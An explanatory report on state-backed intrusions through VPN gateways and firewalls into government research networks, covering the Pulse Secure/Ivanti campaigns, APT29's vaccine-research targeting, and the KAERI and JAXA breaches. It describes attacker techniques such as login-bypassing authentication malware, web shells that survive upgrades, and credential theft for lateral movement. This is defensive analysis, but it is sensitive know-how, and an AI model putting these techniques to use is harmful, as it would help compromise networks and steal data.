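# Edge devices and VPN appliances as the entry point into government research networks

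## What edge appliances are and why intruders start there

An edge device, or edge appliance, is a firewall, VPN gateway, load balancer or router that sits between an organisation's network and the internet. Organisations buy these devices for protection and remote access. Intruders working for states have also used them to break into networks, and since 2019 their victims have included a nuclear research institute in South Korea, Japan's space agency and a Dutch defence research network. Intruders particularly favour devices that the manufacturer no longer updates, because they open a path into networks that are otherwise modern and well supported, according to *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

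### A remote login, step by step

A firewall passes or blocks traffic according to a list of rules. A virtual private network (VPN) gateway lets remote staff log in and then passes their traffic into the internal network. Many products do both jobs in one box.

Suppose a chemist at a public institute is travelling and wants a file of measurements from a server at work. Her laptop runs a VPN program, which opens an encrypted connection to the institute's gateway over the hotel's wifi. The connection first reaches the institute's outer firewall. A well-kept firewall blocks all traffic except what its rules allow, but one rule has to let anyone reach the gateway, because staff may connect from any country.

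The gateway returns a login page, and the chemist enters her name, her password and a one-time code. To check the password, the gateway queries the directory, an internal server that lists the organisation's accounts and what each may open. In many organisations this is Microsoft's Active Directory, and a common protocol for querying it is LDAP. The gateway has its own directory account for these queries. If the password is right, the gateway sends the laptop a session token, a long random string that the laptop attaches to each later request so that the chemist does not have to log in again. From then on, the gateway decrypts whatever the laptop sends and forwards it to the internal network.

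The network diagram in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security considerations for edge devices* (2025) has another barrier, an internal firewall between the zone that outsiders can reach and the zone that holds the working servers. This is an example of segmentation, dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. At an institute without segmentation, the chemist's laptop can now reach the file server, the payroll server and most other machines, much as if she had plugged it into a network socket in her office.

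### What draws intruders to these devices

An edge device has to answer strangers. It has a public address that anyone can reach from anywhere, and intruders can search the internet for such devices and probe them for flaws. Nobody at the institute has to open a bad attachment. The most commonly exploited flaws often work at a distance and need no action by any user, according to the Dutch NCSC's *Managing edge devices* (2024), a factsheet from the Netherlands' National Cyber Security Centre. (Britain has an agency of the same name.)

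Before anyone logs in, the device processes a good deal of complicated input: the opening of an encrypted connection, web requests, form fields, and often messages in SAML, a format one system uses to confirm to another that a user has logged in. A stranger can send malformed data to any of the code that handles this input. In February 2024 Fortinet, a large maker of firewalls, disclosed CVE-2024-21762 (a CVE number is the public identifier of a single software flaw). The flaw allowed a sender with no account to use a web request to make the device write data outside the memory reserved for it, and so to run commands on the device. Two of the flaws that the vendor Ivanti disclosed in its VPN gateways that winter were in the SAML component, according to CISA's *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure* (2024), a joint advisory with the FBI and agencies from four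 other countries. The errors are often elementary. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the previous year's attacks, lists missing input checks and incomplete authorisation as common faults in security and networking products, and describes both as fixable.

Owners of edge devices usually cannot inspect what is running on them. On laptops and servers, organisations install endpoint detection and response software (EDR), which records what programs do and raises an alarm at odd behaviour. Most edge devices have no EDR, because the vendor supplies a closed system and gives the owner little more than a settings page. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the incident-response firm Mandiant's yearly report, explains that these devices also have little storage, so investigators often find few traces to work from. The Dutch NCSC notes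 that in early 2024, owners of Ivanti gateways could not read their own system logs and had to send the files to the vendor for decryption.

Ivanti supplied an integrity checker, which looks for files on the device that differ from the expected ones, but it was unreliable. The checker had reported no mismatch on gateways where CISA found web shells, small programs planted on a web server or appliance to run an intruder's commands. The intruders had overwritten files and altered timestamps to make the device look clean.

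Government agencies have pressed manufacturers to make these devices easier to investigate. In *Guidance on digital forensics and protective monitoring specifications*, the British NCSC asks for records of logins, each program that starts, changed files in critical directories and attempts to clear the logs. An administrator can already get roughly the same records from an ordinary server. Yet in July 2026 one of the agency's technical directors wrote that defenders still often needed reverse engineering or specialist vulnerability research to investigate a device, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Calls on Vendors to Embed ‘Forensic Observability’ in Network Devices*.

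Passwords and session tokens pass through the gateway, and whoever controls it can capture them. Kutscher describes espionage groups that use a device's own packet-capture function to copy unencrypted passwords and other data from traffic, without needing to break into a workstation or server. Some firewalls also decrypt traffic to inspect it, and an intruder who controls one may be able to read that traffic too.

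The directory accepts the gateway as a legitimate client, and administrators sometimes give the gateway's account far more privileges than it needs. CISA warned that where an Ivanti gateway had access to Active Directory, intruders could "trivially export active domain administrator credentials". A domain administrator's account opens practically every machine that relies on the directory. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security cites a case in which the Chinese group Volt Typhoon broke into a FortiGate firewall on which the owner had stored such an account. The advised remedy is to give the gateway an account with few privileges. SANS, a security training organisation, quotes CISA as attributing the devices' appeal to intruders to their reach into the network and their "integrations with identity management systems".

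### How an intrusion usually runs

The campaign against Ivanti gateways that came to light in the winter of 2023–24 followed the usual order. The intruders first combined two flaws to take control of the device. CVE-2023-46805 let them skip the login, and CVE-2024-21887 let them run commands of their choice. They then planted web shells for persistence, meaning a way back in after a restart or after the owner has fixed the original flaws. When Ivanti published stopgap measures in January, the intruders bypassed them and planted new web shells.

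They then collected the credentials stored on the gateway and began lateral movement, which means moving from the first compromised machine to others on the same network. CISA observed them using remote-login and network-scanning tools already on the appliance, so they needed little software of their own. In some cases they gained control of the whole domain, meaning the directory and the accounts in it. The last step is exfiltration, or copying data out of the victim's network. The Dutch NCSC points out that this can happen well after the break-in and by a route other than the gateway.

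Volexity, the security firm that discovered the campaign, noticed it only when the intruders were already moving around inside a customer's network. Such late detection is to be expected when the gateway has so little monitoring.

Some intruders spread the steps over more than one visit. In 2022 and 2023 a Chinese state group gained access to at least 20,000 FortiGate firewalls and later installed malware on those whose owners it considered relevant, according to the Dutch NCSC's *Ongoing state-sponsored cyber espionage campaign via vulnerable edge devices*. An intruder could therefore have access to an institute's firewall for some time before doing anything further on the network behind it.

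### Zero-days, known flaws and the limits of a patch

A zero-day is a flaw that intruders exploit before the vendor has released a fix. A known flaw is one for which a fix is available, whether or not the victim has installed it. The same flaw can be a zero-day for one victim and a known flaw for another, depending on whether the intruder got in before or after the vendor released the fix. The owner could have prevented the break-in by patching sooner only if the fix came first.

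Attackers exploited CVE-2022-42475, the flaw behind the FortiGate campaign, both before and after its disclosure. According to the Dutch NCSC, the state group knew of the flaw at least two months before it was disclosed and compromised 14,000 devices in that time. Faster patching would not have protected those devices. If they are part of the total of at least 20,000, some 6,000 or more were compromised later, when an update could have helped. Volt Typhoon used the same flaw against the firewall with the stored administrator's account, because the firewall's owner had not installed the fix.

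Recent figures suggest that intruders often exploit flaws before a patch is available. Kutscher estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that exploitation began, on average, a week before the patch came out. Because this figure is an average over flaws, it does not show what share of victims a patch could have saved. If a few spies quietly exploit a flaw in its first week, most of its victims may still be attacked after the patch is out. Charrier and colleagues found 14 zero-days in edge devices in 2025 and think the real number is higher, since so few of these devices carry software that would reveal an attack.

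A flaw can also become public before a patch exists. Exploitation of the Ivanti gateways spread worldwide within three days of the first public report in January 2024, while customers had only the stopgap. CISA's advice to patch within 24 to 48 hours of disclosure is sound, but organisations can follow it only when a fix is available.

Some break-ins involve no software flaw. *FortiBleed* (2026), a briefing for businesses by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that Britain's NCSC warned in June 2026 of a worldwide campaign against Fortinet firewalls and VPN gateways. It says the attackers guessed passwords or tried ones stolen elsewhere, and that a database of the credentials leaked. A software update does not stop someone who has a valid password, but a second login factor often will.

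A patch fixes the faulty code but does not undo what an intruder did before it was installed. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security describes an attack on Cisco equipment in which the intruder used one flaw to create a user account and set its password, and another to write files to the device's flash storage so that the access survived a restart. Patching both flaws would not by itself have deleted the account.

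Stolen credentials are even harder to deal with, because the intruder already has copies elsewhere. A password works until someone changes it, and a session token works until it expires or an administrator cancels it. The gateway asks for the one-time code only at login, so a thief with a live token may never need one. An intruder who returns with an employee's credentials also looks like that employee, which is one reason the Dutch NCSC gives for why such visits are hard to detect.

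Cleaning up is therefore a separate job from patching. CISA tells victims to take the affected machines offline, rebuild them from a clean copy and reset every credential the intruder may have seen, including those for the service accounts that programs use, which people tend to forget. Even these steps may not be enough, because CISA's laboratory tests indicated that an intruder might keep full control of an Ivanti gateway through a factory reset, and the malware from the FortiGate campaign stayed on the devices after owners installed the updates. In extreme cases, owners can remove the intruder only by replacing the hardware.

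Mandiant has seen intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stay in networks for nearly 400 days, but a standard policy is to keep logs for only 90 days. An owner who follows that policy can no longer establish how such an intruder got in, or whether a patch would have helped.

### Research networks and what they hold

The agencies write this guidance for organisations of every kind, and a research institute buys the same appliances, with the same flaws, as a bank. But its users work differently. A telescope, particle accelerator or supercomputer may serve scientists from dozens of institutions, each of whom needs an account and connects from a laptop managed by another employer or by nobody. Visitors' accounts tend to remain after they leave. The gateway has to accept logins from many countries at all hours, so a login at three in the morning from another continent, which might alarm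 a bank, can be routine.

Open-science habits also make research networks harder to defend. Institutes publish staff lists, which help attackers who guess passwords, and research groups expect to share data and machines, which makes network segmentation unpopular. Long computations give administrators a reason to delay updates that interrupt access. These conditions suggest that a stolen account is harder to spot on a research network and gives an intruder access to more of it, but they don't prove that intruders break into research gateways more often than others.

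Some of these networks also hold AI model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Producing the weights can take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone who copies the file can run the model with suitable software and adequate hardware. The owner still has the original and may not notice the copy. Researchers who train or test a model need access to its weights, and those working remotely will often get it through a VPN gateway.

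## Pulse Secure gateways, vaccine researchers and US agencies, 2019 to 2021

In July 2020, Britain, Canada and the United States accused a Russian intelligence group of trying to steal research on COVID-19 vaccines. Nine months later, US officials were searching federal networks for different intruders, probably Chinese, who had entered through the Pulse Connect Secure VPN gateway. Both campaigns exploited the same flaw in that gateway, CVE-2019-11510, which Pulse Secure had fixed in 2019.

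### The vaccine-research advisory

The three governments' joint advisory, published on 16 July 2020, concerned a group known as APT29, Cozy Bear or the Dukes. The US government had earlier named it as one of two groups that broke into the Democratic National Committee's network before the 2016 election, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada, U.K., U.S. decry Russian hackers for targeting vaccine data* (2020).

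The British NCSC and Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), judged that APT29 was almost certainly part of the Russian intelligence services. The NCSC used "almost certain" to mean a probability of 95% or more, according to a press release quoted by the patent-law website IPWatchdog. The US National Security Agency agreed with the attribution. Accounts of CISA's position differ slightly. The NCSC's *Advisory* (2020) reports that CISA endorsed the technical detail and defensive advice, while CSE (2020) reports that CISA also supported the attribution.

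The group's method was simple. UCLA's *Malicious Activity Targeting COVID-19 Research, Vaccine Development*, a notice for the university's staff, reproduces the relevant passage. APT29 scanned internet addresses that belonged to the research organisations, looking for vulnerable software. Where it found some, it ran public exploits, meaning attack code that someone else had already published. The agencies gave four examples of flaws that had worked for the group:

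- CVE-2019-11510 in Pulse Secure's VPN gateway
- CVE-2018-13379 in Fortinet's FortiGate firewall
- CVE-2019-19781 in Citrix's gateway
- CVE-2019-9670 in Zimbra, an email server

Three of the four are flaws in edge devices. The group also sent spear-phishing emails, each written for a particular recipient, to get passwords for login pages that anyone on the internet could reach.

By then the Pulse Secure flaw was well known. It let an attacker collect administrators' credentials without logging in, according to *US Cybersecurity Agency CISA Alert*, an analysis by the security firm Tenable. Reports linked the flaw to ransomware attacks in January 2020, and in May CISA listed it among the ten most routinely exploited flaws. Pulse Secure had released a fix by the end of 2019, so owners had at least six and a half months to install it before the advisory came out.

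It is harder to say how long any particular institute had left a flaw open. The agencies dated the targeting only to "throughout 2020" and described the exploits as recently published. The year in a CVE number shows when someone assigned the number, which may be well before or after a fix. Some victims may therefore have been weeks behind with their updates, and others more than six months.

The advisory warned that such broad scanning could open many systems of no immediate intelligence value, and that APT29 might keep stolen credentials in case one of those systems became useful later. The FortiGate campaign of 2022 and 2023 followed a similar pattern, in which the attackers gained access first and later installed malware on the victims they considered worth pursuing.

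Once inside, the group used two programs of its own, WellMess and WellMail, which nobody had publicly linked to it before. A third, SoreFang, sent details of the victim's machine to the intruders and fetched further malware. The NCSC thought SoreFang probably targeted devices from Sangfor, a Chinese maker of network equipment, according to *Hackers Look to Steal COVID-19 Vaccine Research*, a notice from Hong Kong's computer emergency centre, HKCERT.

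### What the governments kept back

The three governments did not name any research body that APT29 had entered or describe any stolen files. David Reed, Britain's deputy high commissioner to Canada, told The Canadian Press that whether the Russians had stolen anything had to remain an operational secret. He added that there was no evidence of a delay in discovering a vaccine. The Kremlin's spokesman denied any Russian involvement.

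The chief executive of Providence Therapeutics, a Toronto vaccine developer, said a security firm had identified and stopped one attempted attack. Medicago, another Canadian company, said it knew of attacks on organisations in its field. Officials suggested that the attacks had not been hugely successful, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Officials accuse the Kremlin of cyberattacks on COVID-19 vaccine-related targets*.

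The advisory is therefore good evidence of how APT29 worked, but not of what it gained. The four flaws are examples of those that had given the group a foothold somewhere, so they don't establish that it entered a vaccine laboratory through a Pulse Secure gateway or any of the other three products.

### Pulse Connect Secure becomes an Ivanti product

Ivanti, a Utah software company, bought Pulse Secure in September 2020, according to TechRadar's *Multiple US agencies could have been hacked due to Ivanti flaws*. The company later renamed Pulse Connect Secure as Ivanti Connect Secure, so the gateways that intruders attacked in the winter of 2023–24 belong to the same product line as those in the 2021 campaign.

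On 31 March 2021 Ivanti released its integrity checker for the gateway. A limited number of customers had noticed unusual activity, and the company's bulletin attributed this to attempts to exploit flaws it had patched in 2019 and 2020, so owners of up-to-date gateways could reasonably have felt safe. In April, however, investigators found a zero-day, CVE-2021-22893, which let an intruder run code on the gateway and plant web shells. Ivanti disclosed it on 20 April and released a patch on 3 May. For those 13 days customers had only a workaround, a configuration file they could load onto the device.

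Intruders had also been using three older flaws: CVE-2019-11510, CVE-2020-8243 and CVE-2020-8260. CISA's *Exploitation of Pulse Connect Secure Vulnerabilities* (2021) dates the break-ins to June 2020 or earlier, so some had gone on for at least nine months before Ivanti released the checker.

Most of the public detail comes from Mandiant, which investigated intrusions at defence, government and financial organisations early in 2021. In *Check Your Pulse*, Perez, Jones and colleagues (2021) traced the earliest signs of the intruders to the addresses that the gateways hand out to remote staff. They described 12 families of malware and two groups of attackers, which Mandiant labelled "UNC", for uncategorised, because it couldn't match them to groups it already knew. UNC2630 attacked US defence companies from August 2020 to March 2021, and UNC2717 attacked government agencies around the world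 from October 2020 to March 2021.

Mandiant became more confident in its attribution over the following weeks. In April, Perez and colleagues suspected that UNC2630 worked for the Chinese government and perhaps had ties to APT5, an older espionage group, but they had too little evidence to judge who was behind UNC2717. By late May, Perez, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Re-Checking Your Pulse*, had identified 16 malware families and assessed that both groups' espionage supported Chinese government priorities. They still thought that other groups were probably involved. Bing and Menn (2021), in *US government probes VPN hack within federal agencies, races to find clues*, reported for Reuters that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations "irresponsible and ill-intentioned". The US government had not assigned responsibility by the end of April.

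### How the intruders harvested logins

The intruders altered the gateway's own software to capture passwords. One piece of malware, RADIALPULSE, was a modified version of a script behind one of the device's web pages. Whenever someone logged in through that page, the script also wrote their username and password to a file in a temporary directory. An intruder could collect the file later through a web shell.

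The SLOWPULSE malware modified the library that the gateway used to check logins. Perez and colleagues found four variants. In the first, the gateway still sent the password to the directory over LDAP, but if the directory rejected it, the added code compared it with a secret password that the intruder had chosen. If the two matched, the code changed the rejection to an acceptance. The same variant could overwrite the response from a server that checked the second login factor. Two other variants also appeared to bypass two-factor logins, and the remaining one recorded usernames and passwords.

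A defender who kept logs from both the gateway and the directory could detect the trick, because the directory would record a failed login at the moment the gateway recorded a successful one.

Once the intruders logged in with a stolen account, the gateway gave their computer an address from the range for remote staff, and from there they opened remote-desktop and command-line sessions on internal machines. They renamed their computers to fit the victim's naming scheme. They reached their web shells through hacked home routers and storage devices in the victim's country, which made the traffic resemble ordinary telework.

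After capturing someone's everyday account, the intruders sometimes went after the same person's separate administrator account. Perez and colleagues couldn't work out how the intruders had matched the two. On some valuable servers, the intruders created local administrator accounts outside the organisation's normal controls, and these accounts kept working when staff passwords changed. They installed no backdoors on the internal machines and relied on the gateway alone to get back in.

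The intruders could keep their access even after the owner installed an update, because they had altered the gateway's upgrade script to copy a web shell into the new version before the device restarted. Perez and colleagues advised owners to upgrade from the device's console instead of its web page, because the console used different code.

Shortly before the campaign became public, Mandiant's investigators watched UNC2630 return to dozens of gateways and delete its web shells. In at least one case the group left the altered upgrade script behind, so the next upgrade would have let it back in. The integrity checker could also miss a compromised gateway because it examined only the running version of the software, while the previous version was kept in a separate part of the storage for rollback. Someone who updated before running the checker could get a clean result from a gateway that intruders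 had controlled for months.

### The emergency directive and the five agencies

CISA can issue emergency directives ordering US civilian agencies to act when a threat is serious enough. On 20 April 2021 it issued its third in five months, according to FCW's *CISA issues third emergency directive since SolarWinds* (2021). Suspected Russian intruders had used software from SolarWinds, a network-management company, to enter nine federal agencies.

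CISA's *ED 21-03* gave agencies until 5 pm on Friday 23 April 2021 to find every Pulse Connect Secure gateway they used, including those that contractors ran for them, and run the integrity checker on each. If the checker found altered files, the agency had to disconnect the gateway but leave it powered on so that investigators could copy its memory. If it found none, the agency had to run the checker again every 24 hours or apply Ivanti's workaround. Agencies had to install later updates within 48 hours of release.

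Under the directive, an agency could return a compromised gateway to service only after a forensic examination, a factory reset and an update. The agency also had to change the password of every account that had passed through the device. The directive didn't apply to the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies.

Breaking Defense's *CISA Investigates Possible Hacks of Federal Agencies* (2021) reported that 24 federal agencies used the product and at least five of them had found signs of possible unauthorised access. CISA's Matt Hartman, who gave the figure of five, did not name the agencies, and CISA was still working with each one to establish whether an intrusion had taken place. Five is therefore an early count of suspected cases, which might have included false alarms and missed intrusions hidden by the checker's blind spot.

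Three consultants responding to the break-ins told Bing and Menn that they knew of fewer than 100 victims between them, whereas the Microsoft Exchange attacks of the same year compromised thousands of email servers. The smaller number suggests that the Pulse Secure intruders chose their targets. Victims outside government included defence contractors, solar energy companies and telecommunications firms, and Perez and colleagues also list education among the affected sectors. No public account identifies a government research institute among the victims, so the campaign matters to such institutes mainly as a detailed record of what intruders can do with a gateway.

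One consultant told Bing and Menn that investigators had confirmed data theft "across numerous environments". Perez and colleagues saw intruders gather files on sensitive projects, pack them into archives named to look like Windows updates, and delete the archives after copying them out. They had direct evidence that intruders stole intellectual property with both commercial and military uses, but didn't publish a list of what was taken.

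The victims who came forward reported little harm. Verizon found a compromise in one of its laboratories and said that nobody had stolen data, according to CBS News. A large Californian water authority took one compromised gateway out of service. Victims with serious losses have less reason to come forward, and they may not know how much they lost, because the intruders regularly edited or deleted logs.

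### How far patching would have helped

The vaccine-research campaign, as the three governments described it, depended largely on organizations patching late, because public exploits for known flaws fail against a gateway with the fix installed. The attackers also used phishing, which did not depend on late patching.

US agencies attribute APT29 to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. According to CISA's *Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) Cyber Operations*, the SVR also used the Citrix flaw, CVE-2019-19781, against a VPN appliance in a separate incident while the flaw was still a zero-day. The intruders used credentials exposed in the break-in to log in to systems on the network, then tried to establish themselves on several systems that did not require a second login factor. Prompt patching would have closed the flaw in the summer of 2020, but no patch could have stopped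 this earlier intrusion.

The intruders in the Pulse Connect Secure campaign used both flaws that already had patches and one that did not. Nextgov's *CISA Issues Deadline for Federal Agencies to Address Pulse Secure Vulnerabilities* (2021) noted that patches for three of the four flaws had been available, some since 2019. Mandiant also saw intruders use CVE-2021-22893 against fully patched gateways.

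It is unclear whether attackers more often got in through the zero-day or the older flaws. The US health department's *Pulse Secure Vulnerabilities Analyst Note* describes the customers attacked through the zero-day as a small number, which suggests that the older flaws were the more common way in. But Perez and colleagues often couldn't determine how a break-in had begun, because the intruders had destroyed the evidence or a later upgrade had overwritten it. Owners who updated promptly may therefore have erased the evidence of a zero-day attack, and the count would miss those cases.

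CISA warned that here, too, stolen passwords would still work after the patch was installed. An institute that installed the 2019 patch in the summer of 2020 was still exposed to anyone who had stolen its passwords that spring, unless it had changed them all.

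## The Korean atomic institute and the Japanese space agency

The governments did not name the research bodies in the vaccine campaign, but two national institutes in East Asia have publicly confirmed break-ins. In May 2021, outsiders got into the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) through a flaw in its VPN system. The Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) concluded that intruders had probably also used a VPN flaw to enter its network in 2023. Neither institute has publicly named the maker of its device.

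### Thirteen addresses at KAERI

KAERI, in Daejeon, develops reactor and nuclear fuel technology for the South Korean state. *North Korean APT group Kimsuky allegedly hacked South Korea's atomic research agency* (Paganini, 2021) reports that attackers broke into the institute on 14 May 2021 and that it discovered the breach only on 31 May. Records showed unauthorised access from 13 internet addresses. KAERI blocked the attackers' addresses, shut down the VPN and installed a security update.

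The institute announced that an unidentified outsider had connected to some of its systems, but it did not say which. It added that it faced about ten attacks a year and that none had succeeded before, so this was probably an actual breach, as 문 reported in *北, 원자력연구원 해킹?* for the South Korean daily JoongAng Ilbo.

KAERI made this admission only after the magazine Sisa Journal had reported the break-in and the institute had denied it, according to Arghire's *South Korean Atomic Energy Research Institute Confirms Cyberattack*. KAERI then gave two explanations for the denial, one implying that it was deliberate and the other that it was an error. It told the National Assembly that it "could not speak truthfully because the case is under investigation", according to Na's *Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute Breached by North Korean Reconnaissance Bureau Hackers*. But Kim Bong-su's *Korea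 Atomic Energy Research Institute Admits 'Hacking' Incident* reported that the institute blamed a mistake by an employee, who had spoken while staff suspected an intrusion but had not confirmed any damage.

### Who made the link to North Korea

IssueMakersLab, a group of malware analysts in Seoul, linked the intrusion to Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group. Ha Tae-keung, an opposition lawmaker on the parliamentary intelligence committee, made the link public on 18 June. Verdict reported that the analysts had traced one of the 13 addresses to Kimsuky, but Kim Rahn (2021) wrote in *North Korea hacked into South Korean nuclear energy institute* that "some" of them led there. According to Ha's office, the trail led to a server that Kimsuky had used the year before to attack a company working on COVID-19 vaccines.

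Ha also pointed to a trace of an email ID belonging to Moon Chung-in, a former presidential adviser whose email was hacked in 2018. Ha called this decisive evidence of North Korean involvement. That is too strong, because intruders can rent servers or take over other people's, and a stolen email ID can pass from one group to another. KAERI said in June that it was still investigating who was responsible.

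South Korea's National Intelligence Service supported the attribution a few weeks later. Its officials told the intelligence committee on 8 July that they believed North Korea was behind the attack and had worked through organisations in a third country, according to *Nuclear research institute hacked by North for 12 days* (이, 2021). The public knows of this briefing through Ha, and the service has not published its evidence.

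### What the intruders achieved there

Accounts of the damage conflict. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of South Korean nuclear research center* (2021), a short entry in a list of state-backed attacks, reports that the institute detected the intrusion in mid-May and removed malicious code from its VPN before the code could run. KAERI itself, however, announced that an intruder had accessed its internal systems. Removing the code in time would not prove that nobody got in, because an intruder with a working VPN connection can look around a network without running malware on the gateway.

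According to 이, Ha said after the intelligence service's briefing that the institute had possibly been open to North Korea for longer, about 12 days, and that officials had found no leak of technology data. Seventeen days passed between the break-in and its discovery, so the intruders may have stopped connecting several days before anyone noticed. Ha had earlier accused the intelligence service of covering up North Korean hacking, so he is unlikely to have played down its findings. However, the finding of no leak depends on how complete the institute's logs were, and nobody has published that information.

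Before the briefing, South Korean newspapers had said that reactor designs and manuals might have leaked. Jeong Dong-wook, a professor of energy systems engineering at Chung-Ang University, told 문 that North Korea lacks the industry to build a power station, even with a full set of drawings. He thought the country might use some of KAERI's technology to upgrade its graphite-moderated reactor.

It is also unclear whether KAERI could have prevented the break-in by updating sooner. The institute announced on 18 June that it had installed a fix, but no published account gives the fix's release date. *North Korean hackers breach South Korea's atomic research agency through VPN bug* (Cimpanu, 2021) reports that the VPN vendor's name was blacked out in documents presented to the press. Without the name, outsiders can't look up the flaw or establish whether it was a zero-day on 14 May.

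Years later, state auditors checked a sample of servers at four South Korean research institutes. Two of the institutes had reported 173 flaws as fixed, but 119 of these were still open, according to the newspaper 세계일보's report on the audit, *정부출연硏 보안 비상… HDD 690대 무단 탈거*. The wider audit included KAERI, but the newspaper did not name the two institutes.

### From a VPN device to Microsoft 365

In a statement issued on 5 July, JAXA (2024) gave a clearer account of how its attacker advanced. The attacker probably exploited a flaw in a VPN device to reach internal servers and computers, and the agency thought it highly likely that the flaw had already been announced. The attacker then spread further through the network, obtained information about users' accounts, and used it to enter JAXA's Microsoft 365, a cloud service for email, documents and messages.

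A week later, JAXA's president, Hiroshi Yamakawa, said that the attacker had posed as a legitimate user of the service (Yamakawa, 2024, *JAXA President Monthly Press Conference July 2024*). The attacker had used several previously unknown pieces of malware on the internal network, which made the intrusion hard to detect.

JAXA did not explain why account details from its own network worked in the cloud. A common reason is that organisations copy the accounts in their internal directory to Microsoft 365 so that staff need only one password. Press reports suggest that the intruders reached JAXA's directory. Vumetric's *Japanese Space Agency JAXA hacked in summer cyberattack* (2023), a summary of press coverage, quotes a JAXA official as saying that, with the Active Directory server hacked, it was "very likely that most of the information was visible".

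Microsoft 365 runs on Microsoft's computers, outside the customer's firewall, and staff can normally log in from anywhere, so an intruder with a working account may no longer need the VPN device. JAXA has not disclosed whether the stolen accounts required a second login factor, or whether the service blocked logins from computers the agency didn't manage.

The cloud service also made the clean-up harder. When JAXA learned of the intrusion, it blocked the malicious connections and disconnected every compromised server and computer. Those measures work against an intruder on the internal network, but a stolen cloud account can still be used when the office network is offline. Network segmentation has the same limit because it protects machines inside the organisation, and these files were in the cloud. JAXA found signs of access to Microsoft 365 only during its investigation. A specialist team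 from Microsoft then checked the service and found no further breaches.

### What the accounts opened

JAXA confirmed that the attacker had obtained some of the information it kept in Microsoft 365, including personal information and material about its work with outside organisations. It said information from the servers and computers "may have been breached". Japan's police later listed Microsoft 365, the servers and the computers as sources of the leak, according to *令和６年におけるサイバー空間をめぐる脅威の情勢等について（抜粋）* (2025), a digest of the national threat report by the Nagasaki police (長崎県警察). JAXA withheld further details because of its relationships with the third parties involved.

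The only public figures for the scale of the theft come from the press. The newspaper Asahi Shimbun reported that the intruders took over about 200 accounts and might have opened more than 10,000 files, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers hijack high-level accounts and sensitive data of JAXA’s execs*. JAXA's statement contains neither number.

According to the same report, the 200 accounts included those of about five of the nine board members, including Yamakawa. More than 1,000 of the files came from over 40 outside companies and organisations, among them NASA, the European Space Agency and Toyota, which is working with JAXA on a crewed lunar rover. The intruders also reportedly stole personal data on around 5,000 employees of JAXA and associated companies. If the figures are right, a flaw in one agency's VPN device exposed documents from dozens of organisations that had no control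 over the device.

JAXA said the compromised systems did not handle sensitive information about launch vehicles or satellite operations. This can be true even if the Asahi Shimbun's account is accurate, because a board member's mailbox may contain negotiating positions, budgets and plans for joint missions without any data needed to fly a rocket.

Official statements about the damage changed as the investigation went on. In November 2023 JAXA said the intruders had accessed a server for general administration. On 21 June 2024 officials said they knew of no leak, and the science minister, Masahito Moriyama, believed there had been no actual damage, according to ABC News' *Japan's space agency was hit by multiple cyberattacks*. Two weeks later JAXA confirmed that data had leaked from the cloud. The earlier reassurances had mainly concerned the server and rocket and satellite data.

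### A short time to patch and a long time to notice

A fix probably existed when the intruders entered JAXA, but the agency may have had little time to install it. The maker of the network equipment disclosed the flaw in June 2023 so that customers would update their software or take other countermeasures, according to Jiji Press' *JAXAにサイバー攻撃 不正アクセス、機微情報含まず* (2023). *JAXA Hit by Cyberattacks Even after Countermeasures*, a later Jiji report, dates the attack to the same month. If both dates are right, JAXA had less than a month, and perhaps only a few days, to install the fix. The research bodies in the vaccine campaign had far longer to install the Pulse Secure fix.

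In November 2023 JAXA was still examining whether it had responded adequately to the disclosure. Its July statement gives no conclusion, but it lists "establishing an operation to respond to vulnerabilities promptly" among its short-term measures, so JAXA evidently thought its earlier arrangements were too slow.

Owners can't assume that nobody will find a vulnerable device before they patch it. In 2024, Japanese police sensors recorded an average of about 9,520 suspicious access attempts per IP address per day, including scans for vulnerable systems. Most of the attempts came from abroad.

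JAXA learned of the intrusion from an external organisation in October 2023, about four months after the reported date of the attack. JAXA did not name the organisation, but The Record's *Japan's space agency hit by cyberattack* reported that law enforcement had contacted the agency.

In August 2023 Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) published a more general alert about attacks on security products at the edge of organisations' networks, according to Trend Micro's explainer *ネットワーク貫通型攻撃とは?* (2024). By then the intruders had probably been inside JAXA for one or two months. An update alone would no longer have shut them out, but a search of the VPN device and the machines behind it might have revealed them two months before they were found.

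In January 2025, Japan's National Police Agency attributed more than 200 attacks since 2019 to MirrorFace, a group it linked to China. ABC News' *Japan links hacker MirrorFace to dozens of cyberattacks targeting security, tech data* reports that the group exploited VPN flaws in a series of these attacks between February and October 2023, and that JAXA was one of its targets. The police based their conclusion on the attacks' targets, methods and infrastructure. JAXA's own statement did not name a culprit.

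The VPN attacks involved 37 organisations in industries such as semiconductors, communications and aerospace, according to The Japan News' *Chinese hacking group has launched over 200 cyberattacks on Japanese gov’t, firms* (2025). Investigators confirmed no leak in most of the MirrorFace attacks that the police counted, so the loss at JAXA was unusual among the known cases. The group had earlier relied mainly on emails with malicious attachments, most of which the police dated to between December 2019 and July 2023. It was already attacking VPN devices before the main run of emails ended.

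### Attacked again through VPN devices

JAXA had reason to expect further attacks. Hackers had targeted it along with other Japanese organisations, roughly 200 in all, in 2016 and 2017, according to Arab News. The Japan News attributed those attacks to a different Chinese group. After the notification in October 2023, JAXA also knew that a VPN device was the likely entry point.

Intruders nevertheless got into JAXA's network several more times from January 2024. JAXA confirmed that these intrusions, like the one in 2023, targeted VPN devices and that some used zero-days. It reported no loss of information from them. *JAXA Hit by Cyberattacks Even after Countermeasures*, published two weeks before JAXA's statement, dates the start of the repeated intrusions to autumn 2023 and cites informed sources who feared that the intrusions had exposed communications with partners such as Toyota. JAXA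 later attributed the confirmed leak to the 2023 attack alone.

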